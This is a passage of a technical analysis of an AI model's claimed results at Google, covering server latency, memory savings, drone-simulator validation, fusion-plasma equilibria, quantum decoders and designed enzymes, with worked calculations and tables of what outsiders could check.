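A page may need replies from many servers and can't finish until the last one arrives. If each page makes 100 calls and each call has a 1% chance of being slow, about 63% of pages will be slow (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Jeff Dean and Luiz André Barroso, both at Google, used this example in their 2013 article *The Tail at Scale*.

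Reducing the share of slow calls to 0.1% would cut the share of slow pages to about 10%. Cutting it to 1% would require no more than about one slow call in 10,000. Engineers at large companies therefore usually look at the 99th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 1% of replies exceed, as well as the average.

The calculation assumes that slow calls are independent. If the only cause of delay were an overloaded database that slowed all 100 of a page's calls at once, only 1% of pages would be slow. The calculation also overstates the problem for YouTube's comments, because a video can start before its comments have loaded.

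Engineers can shorten the worst delays without making any server faster. Dean and Barroso describe sending a second copy of a request to another server if the first hasn't replied after a short wait, then using whichever answer arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers, they waited 10 ms before sending the second copy. This reduced the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests. Tuning YouTube's comment servers could therefore produce a dramatic gain or one that no viewer would notice.

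Anyone can time how long comments take to load with a browser's developer tools. But without the date of Argon's change, an outsider couldn't separate its effects from those of YouTube's many other updates. If Google used the gain to run fewer servers, as in the last row of the table, viewers wouldn't see most of the benefit.

### Memory in the data centers

The memory claim is even harder to interpret. The work could have reduced the memory one program needs, changed how an operating system shares memory among programs, or improved how jobs are assigned to machines.

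Google had automated some of this work long before Argon. In 2019, Lagar-Cavilla and colleagues described a system that compresses data that programs haven't used for a while. A machine learning program regularly retuned the system as the data centers' work changed. Storing the compressed data cost at least 67% less than storing it in ordinary memory. But only about a third of the memory held data that was idle enough, and the system compressed about a fifth of that, so the overall saving was about 0.67 × 0.33 × 0.2, or 4%. Google could describe the same system with either 67% or 4%, and a future figure for Argon's memory work would need the same scrutiny.

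Saving memory can also slow a program down. Reading compressed data took about 6 microseconds, dozens of times as long as reading ordinary memory. If Argon reduced a program's memory use, someone would have to check that the change didn't cause more of the rare slow replies that Dean and Barroso warn about.

### What ECO and AlphaEvolve saved

Google has published much more detail about two earlier AI systems for saving computing power. One is ECO (Efficient Code Optimizer), which Lin, Maas and colleagues at Google described in 2025. ECO collects wasteful patterns that engineers removed in past changes to make code faster. It then searches Google's billions of lines of code for similar patterns, and a language model that Google trained for this task writes an edit for each one.

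For example, suppose a C++ program collects 1,000 comments in a list without reserving space for them. If the list starts with room for one comment and doubles whenever it runs out of room, the program requests memory 11 times and copies 1,023 comments. Reserving room for 1,000 comments at the start takes one extra line of code and avoids all the copying.

ECO checks each edit automatically and then sends it to engineers for code review, like any other change. After submission, it measures the edit's effect on the running program. By the time of the paper, Google had accepted more than 6,400 of its submissions, which changed over 25,000 lines, or about four lines each. Fewer than 0.5% of the submissions, at most a few dozen, caused trouble in production. The savings averaged more than 500,000 processor cores per quarter, adjusted for differences in core speed. If the submissions were spread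 over about a year, each saved around 300 cores on average, though a few edits to heavily used libraries probably account for much of the total.

Agents have made it cheap to look for such small savings. Riley reports that Argon's introductory prices for outside developers were due to double after 30 November, to $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a job that reads 50 million tokens and writes 2 million costs $240, in the same range as renting one cloud processor core for a year. Paying an engineer to review the change may well cost more than running the agent.

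The other system is AlphaEvolve, which has language models write many versions of a program, scores each version automatically and develops the best ones further. Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they had applied it to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while half of its cores are idle, and those cores are then useless because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. If the job needs a share *c* of a machine's free cores and a share *m* of its free memory, then

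score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 if *c* and *m* are equal and to more if they differ, so the formula favors machines where the job would use up cores and memory evenly. Here is an invented job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free during the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
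| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 cores, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.6 | 12 cores, 4 GB |

The job goes to machine A. On machine B, it would leave 12 cores with so little memory that few other jobs could use them.

Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator of Google's data centers, using recent jobs that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. Google then deployed it in all of them, and measurements confirmed the simulator's prediction. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The team chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read its few lines of code, predict what the code will do and debug it.

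Both results make the YouTube and memory claims easier to believe, but make it harder to know how much credit Argon deserves. ECO found thousands of improvements with an older model, and it might have found the comment-server improvements too. *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates* (Spier, 2026) describes similar work at OpenAI, which uses always-on agents to keep its chatbot fast. Using Argon to tune a server was probably fairly routine by October 2026. The main difference is in the reporting. The ECO and AlphaEvolve papers give totals across Google's data centers, while the YouTube project is a single success that Google picked for a launch.

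### What a drone simulator calculates

AlphaEvolve's formula worked in practice because the simulator matched the real data centers closely enough. Wing's drone simulator also has to match reality closely enough, but it must get the physics right as well. The drones use one set of propellers to take off vertically and another to fly forward on fixed wings, and they hover while lowering a package on a line.

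A simulator for such a drone advances in steps of perhaps a thousandth of a second. The flight software, ideally the same program that flies the real drone, sends commands to simulated motors. The simulator adds up the forces on the drone, divides by its mass to get the acceleration, and updates its speed and position. It then calculates the drone's sensor readings, including the sensors' usual errors, and the flight software uses them to compute its next commands.

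The errors in the table are illustrations, not faults that anyone has reported in Wing's simulator.

| Part of the simulator | What it calculates | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Weight, lift from the wings and drag from the air | Leaving out the drag of a package hanging below the drone |
| Rotors | Thrust and power at each motor speed | Ignoring that neighboring rotors disturb each other's air |
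| Wind | Speed and direction of the air, including gusts | Taking a "west wind" to blow toward the west |
| Sensors | Readings of position, speed and tilt, with noise and delays | Delivering position readings instantly |
| Battery | Voltage and remaining charge | Treating a cold or old battery like a new one |

Small errors can grow on their way through the calculation. A hovering drone stays up by pushing air down. The thrust grows with the square of the speed of that air, so a drone with four times the weight has to push the air twice as fast. The power is the thrust times the speed of the air, so it grows with the weight to the power 1.5. The full formula for an ideal rotor is

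power = *W*^1.5 / √(2 × *ρ* × *A*)

where *W* is the weight as a force, *ρ* is the density of the air and *A* is the total area that the rotors sweep. An invented drone with a mass of 6 kilograms and a rotor area of 0.3 square meters would need about 530 watts. If it is really 5% heavier, it needs 1.05^1.5 = 1.076 times as much, or about 570 watts. An error of 5% in the weight has become an error of about 7.6% in the power.

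The effect on the whole flight is smaller if the drone spends most of its time flying on its wings. If hovering uses 30% of the energy, the hover error adds about 2.3% to the total. Hovering also takes about 3.4% more power at 35 °C than at 15 °C, because the air is about 6.5% less dense. A simulator with a fixed air density would get this wrong every summer, and the error would look very much like a small error in weight.

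### Checking the simulator against real flights

Engineers check a simulator by giving it the conditions of a real flight, such as the drone's weight and the measured wind, and comparing its output with the flight's record. They can do this in two ways, both of which can give misleading results.

Engineers can feed the recorded motor commands into the simulator and see where the simulated drone goes, but small errors build up quickly. If the simulated acceleration is wrong by 0.1 meters per second squared, the drone is off course by 5 centimeters after one second, 5 meters after ten seconds and 180 meters after a minute. Even a good simulator can therefore be far off by the end of a flight, so engineers compare stretches of a few seconds instead.

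Alternatively, engineers can let the flight software steer the simulated drone along the same route. The software corrects for errors in the simulator as it would for a gust of wind. If the simulated rotors are too weak, it runs them faster, and the drone still follows the route almost perfectly. The motor speeds and battery use wouldn't match the record, so engineers need to compare those as well as the drone's position.

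Totals can hide errors too. Suppose a drone flies 10 kilometers out and 10 back at 30 meters per second relative to the air, with a headwind of 5 meters per second on the way out. The trip out takes 400 seconds and the trip back takes 286. A simulator with the wind reversed would predict 286 seconds out and 400 back. The total would still be right, so an engineer who compared only total flight times would miss the mistake.

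US aviation rules specify how closely simulators for training airline pilots have to match test flights. At the most demanding level, the simulated airspeed during a normal takeoff has to stay within 3 knots of the airspeed recorded in the test flight, and the height within 20 feet. Wing could publish the same kind of comparison, although these rules don't cover a drone company's engineering simulator.

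### A correct fix can make predictions worse

When an agent finds an error in a simulator, fixing it may not make the simulator's predictions more accurate. Suppose Argon reviews a hypothetical drone simulator (not Wing's) and notices that it leaves out the winch that lowers the package, which makes the simulated drone 5% too light. An engineer can confirm the error by weighing a real drone. Argon then proposes adding the missing weight, but nobody has yet shown that the new version predicts real flights any better.

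Correcting the drone's weight may well make the simulator's predictions worse. A simulated drone that is 5% too light needs 7.4% too little power to hover. Perhaps engineers noticed years ago that the predictions were too low, didn't find out why, and raised the simulated power by 8% to match the flight records. The two errors would then cancel almost exactly. If somebody corrects the weight but leaves the adjustment in place, the simulator will predict 8% too much power. Correcting the weight is still right, but the engineers have to remove the adjustment too, and an agent that reads only the code may not know why it is there.

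A wrong fix can also bring the predictions closer to the flight records. If a sensor reports too little wind, an engineer can make up for it by increasing the simulated drag until the battery use comes out right. That works for the flights she used and fails when the wind comes from another direction. The fair test is on flights that played no part in designing the fix, with a range of weights, temperatures and winds. These are invented results of such a test:

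| Test flights | Share of flights | Average error in energy use before the fix | Average error after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm weather | 80% | 6% | 2% |
| Windy weather | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 6.2% | 3.8% |

The overall error has fallen by more than a third, but the simulator has become less accurate on windy days, when a drone is most likely to run low on battery. Wing would have good reasons to reject this fix, although a launch post could accurately call it a large improvement.

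An agent may also report a simulator's deliberate simplifications as errors. Every simulator has them, because modeling every swirl of air around every rotor would be far too slow to run thousands of times. Someone who knows the simulator has to decide which of the agent's findings matter. Weale and colleagues likewise had to reject most of Argon's proposals for ADK.

### Evidence from Google's robots

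Argon can build useful physical simulations, judging by Google's work with robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how the model controlled Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it learned to step on the pedal of a trash bin and throw away soda cans. Argon first built a copy of the bin in the physics simulator MuJoCo for practice.

The cornhole robot shows that such a simulation can be nearly right and still need correcting with real trials. According to Ho (何, 2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, Argon practiced the throws in a simulation it had built from a video and camera measurements. It then watched the real robot's throws and adjusted the release point by a few centimeters before the robot hit the hole seven times in a row.

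Another of Google's robot experiments includes real-world results, which are missing for Wing. InternetUA reports that Argon built a simulation from a single photo of a table and generated more than 4,500 practice episodes in it. After a robot trained on these episodes, its success rate on real tasks rose from 56% to 75%, and its average time fell from 35 seconds to 24.

The article doesn't give the number of attempts, which affects how likely it is that chance explains the improvement. If the robot made the same number of attempts before and after the training, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 16. It would then have succeeded 9 times before and 12 times after, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 400 attempts each time, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

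Even a solid result with a tabletop robot would be weak evidence about Wing. Argon built the robot simulations from scratch, so almost anything it made would have been an improvement on having none. Wing's engineers have used their simulator alongside real flights and have probably fixed most of the obvious errors. The remaining errors are likely to be subtle or to cancel each other out, as with the missing winch.

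### What Wing has made public

Wing has published little about how its simulator works, and it hasn't released the simulator's code or a comparison with its flight records. Wing has contributed to InterUSS, an open-source project that helps drone operators share flight plans so their drones stay apart. But InterUSS doesn't model rotors or batteries, so outsiders can't use it to check what Argon found.

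There is also no public sign that Wing adopted or rejected any fix from Argon's review. "Reviewed" could mean that Argon found a serious error that had misled Wing's engineers for years, or that it read the code and listed suspicions that nobody has followed up. The second reading is safer, because Google would have had good reason to advertise a fix that was shown to improve the simulator.

Wing has made hundreds of thousands of deliveries, so it has the data for a proper test. It could run the simulator with and without Argon's fixes on a few thousand recent flights. Without revealing any code, it could then publish each version's average error in predicted battery use, separately for calm and windy weather.

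## Scientific results that others can test

Wing has to test its drone simulator against real flights. Researchers who simulate fusion plasmas can also test their programs against exact mathematical solutions, and Argon helped find new solutions. That work is the best documented of the scientific results in Google's launch post, because the formulas are public. Google has released much less about its work on quantum computing and enzymes.

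### What Grad's conjecture says

The fuel in a fusion reactor is so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. No solid wall could hold it, but a magnetic field can. The plasma is in equilibrium if the magnetic force balances the push of the pressure at every point:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇*p* and ∇ · **B** = 0

Here **B** is the magnetic field, *p* is the pressure, and ∇ × **B** is the electric current in suitable units. Under these equations, each field line stays on a surface of equal pressure. In a reactor, the surfaces should be nested doughnuts around a central loop, the magnetic axis, where the pressure is highest.

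A tokamak, the most common type of fusion device, looks nearly the same from every side, and physicists have known exact equilibria for that shape for decades. A stellarator's twisted field lacks this symmetry. In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured that smooth equilibria with varying pressure exist only in symmetric shapes. He later restated the conjecture to say that no asymmetric equilibria form families that change smoothly with a parameter. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) quotes a precise modern version, which permits only equilibria with mirror, axial or helical symmetry.

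Grad had good reason to doubt that asymmetric equilibria exist. On some surfaces, the field lines close on themselves after a few trips around the doughnut. The total of length divided by field strength along each closed line must be the same for every line on a surface, or the current becomes infinite somewhere. In a tokamak, the lines are rotated copies of each other, so the totals match automatically. Without symmetry, they would have to match on each of infinitely many surfaces at once, which seems unlikely.

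A counterexample is a field that meets all the conjecture's conditions but has none of the permitted symmetries. One family of such fields is enough to disprove the conjecture.

### Who disproved it

Two papers from September 2026 disproved the conjecture, and neither used Gemini. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) disproved it first, in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*. They wrote a detailed roadmap for the proof in July and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic fill in the technical details. They also provided a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their proof shows that the equilibria exist but doesn't give a formula for them. The magnetic field in these equilibria is zero on the axis.

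*Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) then gave explicit formulas for two more families. Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed all the equations by hand.

His first family starts from a known tokamak-like field. In that field, the force from the bending of the field lines at a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) is simply (−*x*, −*y*, −4*z*), so each component depends only on its own coordinate. Landreman stretched the field by one factor along *x* and another along *y*. The stretch leaves the formula for the force unchanged, although the field no longer looks the same from every side. The pressure

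*p* = constant − (*x*² + *y*² + 4*z*²)/2 − |**B**|²/2

then balances the forces exactly.

### What Argon added

Both of Landreman's families still have stellarator symmetry, meaning the plasma keeps its shape when rotated half a turn about a horizontal axis. His paper suggested looking for solutions without this symmetry because they would be useful for testing fusion codes. A team from Google DeepMind then worked on the problem with him, and Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 7 October in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*.

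The new formulas add one parameter to each family. In the first family, the vertical part of Landreman's field is 1 − *s*, where *s* depends only on the horizontal position. The new version is

*B*_z = 1 − *s* − 2*τ*₀*z*

with matching changes to the rest of the field. The extra term changes sign between the top and bottom halves of the plasma, which breaks the symmetry. Setting *τ*₀ to zero brings back Landreman's field. In the second family, Landreman had assumed that a certain constant was a real number, and the new version lets it be complex.

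These changes are simple in hindsight. Argon also had a good starting point, since the team gave a small group of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's paper and a list of its open questions. According to Issan and colleagues, promising candidates appeared "within hours". The team chose the problem, steered the agents, ran several rounds of critical review and independently rederived every result. Argon also drafted parts of the paper and wrote code to check the formulas. The paper doesn't report how long the team's own work took.

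*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* accurately describes the result as a broader class of counterexamples. The AI spent a few hours extending Landreman's solutions, after the conjecture had been disproved. Udinmwen's (2026) press article, *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, is less careful, because it contrasts those few hours with 59 years of human failure.

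### Testing a fusion code with an exact answer

Programs such as VMEC, DESC and SPEC approximate stellarator equilibria by describing the plasma's shape as a sum of waves and adjusting the size of each wave until the forces nearly balance. With stellarator symmetry, half of the wave sizes are zero, so programs usually skip them, and a symmetric test would not reveal a bug in the code for that half.

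To use the new solutions, an engineer gives the program the exact outer surface and pressure, lets it calculate the inside, and compares the result with the formula. The table shows some of the correct answers, calculated from the formulas with the other parameters fixed at *ε* = 0.5, *δ* = 1/64 and zero pressure at the edge.

| Quantity | Landreman's field (*τ*₀ = 0) | New field (*τ*₀ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
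| Volume of the plasma, in the formulas' own units | 0.267 | 0.411 |
| Average plasma pressure divided by average magnetic pressure | 3.51% | 4.49% |
| Half-widths of the magnetic axis, seen from above | 0.866 and 0.866 | 1.118 and 0.957 |
| Turns a field line makes the short way around for each trip the long way | 2 | 2 |

If a program gives 4.6% instead of 4.49%, the engineer can increase the number of waves. The error should shrink toward zero, and if it stops shrinking, the program probably has a bug. Before these formulas existed, she could compare two programs, but both might have made the same mistake.

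A program that passes has solved the equations correctly, but that doesn't mean it can predict how a real plasma behaves. The equations leave out turbulence, for example, and an equilibrium can be unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop.

In their next paper, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, Issan, José and colleagues (November 2026) gave three families of exact solutions whose shape can repeat any number of times around the ring. Earlier exact solutions repeated at most twice, while the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X has five repeats and Japan's Large Helical Device has ten. They also proved that all three families are unstable, so the solutions aren't suitable as reactor designs. For one family, they also worked out the field just outside the plasma, which lets engineers test programs that have to find the plasma's edge. They credit Gemini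 4 agents in Antigravity but don't specify which Gemini 4 model the agents ran on.

Other researchers have already gone further. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) constructs equilibria in doughnut shapes tied into any knot, with no symmetry.

### Why AlphaQubit has to be fast

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors so often that engineers store one reliable "logical" qubit in many physical ones. Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing's biggest challenges* illustrates this with nine physical qubits that hold the information and eight more that repeatedly check whether their neighbors are consistent. A failed check shows that an error occurred nearby, but not which one. AlphaQubit is a decoder that uses a neural network to work out the most likely errors from the record of checks.

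A processor like Google's runs a round of checks about once every microsecond. If the decoder takes 1.6 microseconds per round (an invented number), it falls behind, and the delays grow quickly. Some operations can't start until the decoder has processed all earlier checks, and the processor has to keep checking while it waits. Suppose 10 rounds are waiting when the program reaches the first such operation. The decoder takes 16 microseconds to process them, and 16 new rounds arrive in that time. Those take 25.6 microseconds. Each wait is 1.6 times as long as the one before, so the 40th lasts about 24 minutes.

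With twice the throughput, the decoder would need 0.8 microseconds per round and would keep up. Doubling throughput can therefore make an unusable decoder usable, but it could make little difference to one that already keeps up. A real-time version of AlphaQubit 2, the decoder's successor, handles a logical qubit of 241 physical qubits in under a microsecond per round. If Google's internal version was already that fast, doubling its throughput would mainly let one chip serve more or larger logical qubits.

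### Turning a neural network into one program

A neural network normally runs on a chip as a series of small kernels. Each kernel reads numbers from memory, does one step of the calculation and writes the results back for the next. For a small, fast network, moving the data and starting each kernel can take as long as the calculation. If each of 40 kernels spends 1 microsecond calculating and 1 microsecond moving data and starting up, the series takes 80 microseconds. A single kernel that keeps the intermediate numbers on the chip would take about 41 microseconds.

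Argon helped Google's staff turn an internal version of AlphaQubit into a single kernel of this kind. The summary of the launch post doesn't cover how they divided the work, which chip they used or how they tested the result. As with Gemma on vLLM, some of the speed could have come from reduced accuracy. A proper test would run both versions on the same records of failed checks and compare how often each one gets the logical qubit wrong.

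"Throughput" is also ambiguous. A chip that handles 100 records at once may finish more records per second but take longer on each one. That would help with analyzing stored experimental data, but it could cause problems for a running quantum computer, where each answer must arrive quickly.

Google has been more open about another decoder, Tesseract. *Enhancing Performance of the Tesseract Decoder for Quantum Error Correction* (Grbic, Beni and Shutty, 2025) documents a series of speedups to the open-source program, so outsiders can time it themselves. The AlphaQubit kernel is private, and Google hasn't published its accuracy.

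### A cheaper quantum arcsine

Argon also worked out a routine that calculates the arcsine function on a quantum computer. InternetUA reports that the routine reduces the space-time volume, roughly the number of qubits multiplied by the running time, more than 100-fold compared with existing methods. Scientists confirmed in Lean that the routine is correct.

A Lean proof is a stronger check than a set of tests because it applies to every input covered by its statement. But someone still has to read the statement and make sure it describes the right routine. A proof of correctness also doesn't show that the routine uses 100 times fewer resources, unless the statement includes resource use and the comparison is with the best earlier method. Arcsine is also only one part of a larger algorithm, so by Amdahl's law the improvement to the whole algorithm would be smaller.

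Google has since extended this kind of work with teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*).

### Five new enzymes

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Esterases split esters, a group of compounds that includes fats and some plastics. A serine esterase does this in two steps. First, one of its building blocks, a serine, attacks the ester and bonds to part of it. Water then releases that part, and the enzyme can start again. Designing one is hard because a few atoms have to be in exactly the right places throughout both steps.

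Google's scientists used Argon to design new serine esterases, and five of them showed catalytic activity in laboratory tests. Google hasn't said how many designs it tried, how active the five are or which other tools the scientists used. As a language model, Argon probably ran specialized protein design software instead of generating the structures itself.

An earlier project gives some idea of what to expect. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, David Baker's group at the University of Washington describes testing more than 300 designed proteins from the broader family that includes serine esterases. The group used RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes, and PLACER, which predicts whether the important atoms stay in place during the reaction. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* reports that the group started with 10,000 candidates and that only 1.6% of the designs it first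 tested showed any activity. The newsletter Plenty of Room gives success rates of 5.2% and 18% for later rounds.

The meaning of Google's five depends on how many designs failed:

| Success rate | Designs to test for five active ones, on average |
|---|---|
| 1.6%, Baker Lab's first round | About 310 |
| 5.2%, a later round | About 96 |
| 18%, a still later round | About 28 |

Five working designs would be a remarkably good result for Argon if Google tested 10, but a lower success rate than Baker Lab's first round if it tested 1,000.

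Enzymes described as "active" also vary enormously in speed. Biochemists often measure an enzyme by its catalytic efficiency, which determines how fast it works when the target compound is scarce. Baker Lab's best designs reached about 220,000 per molar per second. At a typical laboratory concentration of one micromolar, such an enzyme splits half of a scarce ester in about three seconds. An enzyme with an efficiency of 100 would need almost two hours, but a sensitive test would still detect its activity. Acetylcholinesterase, a natural esterase in our nerves, exceeds 100 million with its own target and would take a few milliseconds. Designed enzymes are generally still slower than natural ones.

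Some designed proteins complete only the first step and then get stuck. If one micromole of protein splits 0.8 micromoles of ester, each molecule may have worked only once, but if it splits 50 micromoles, the molecules must be repeating the reaction. A careful test also includes a copy of the protein without the crucial serine. If the copy works equally well, the activity comes from something else, perhaps a natural esterase left over from the bacteria that made the protein.

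### What it takes to repeat each result

| Result | What an outsider needs | What Google has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic equilibria | The formulas and ordinary mathematical software | Formulas, derivations and an account of the AI's role |
| Quantum arcsine | The routine, its Lean proof and a count of its cost | A claimed saving and a report that the proof passed |
| AlphaQubit kernel | Both versions of the code, the chip and the test records | "Nearly doubling" |
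| Esterases | The protein sequences, the target compound and the laboratory method | The number of active designs |

Some of these results are much easier to test than others. A student can put the magnetic field formulas into free software and see within minutes whether the forces balance. Confirming that the pressure surfaces are nested doughnut shapes, which holds only up to a certain plasma size, would take a bit longer. To repeat the enzyme work, a laboratory would have to order the genes, produce the proteins and run the tests, which usually takes weeks. Timing the AlphaQubit kernel would take seconds, but requires the code and the same kind of chip.

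A failed test also means different things for different results. If the formulas don't satisfy the equations, the claim is wrong. If an enzyme doesn't work in a second laboratory, the cause may be a bad design, a badly folded protein or the wrong temperature. If a decoder runs only 1.3 times as fast, the cause could be the new chip or the number of records the decoder handles at once, as with the faster version of xTB. Google would therefore have to publish the exact test conditions for the enzymes and the decoder along with the sequences and the code.
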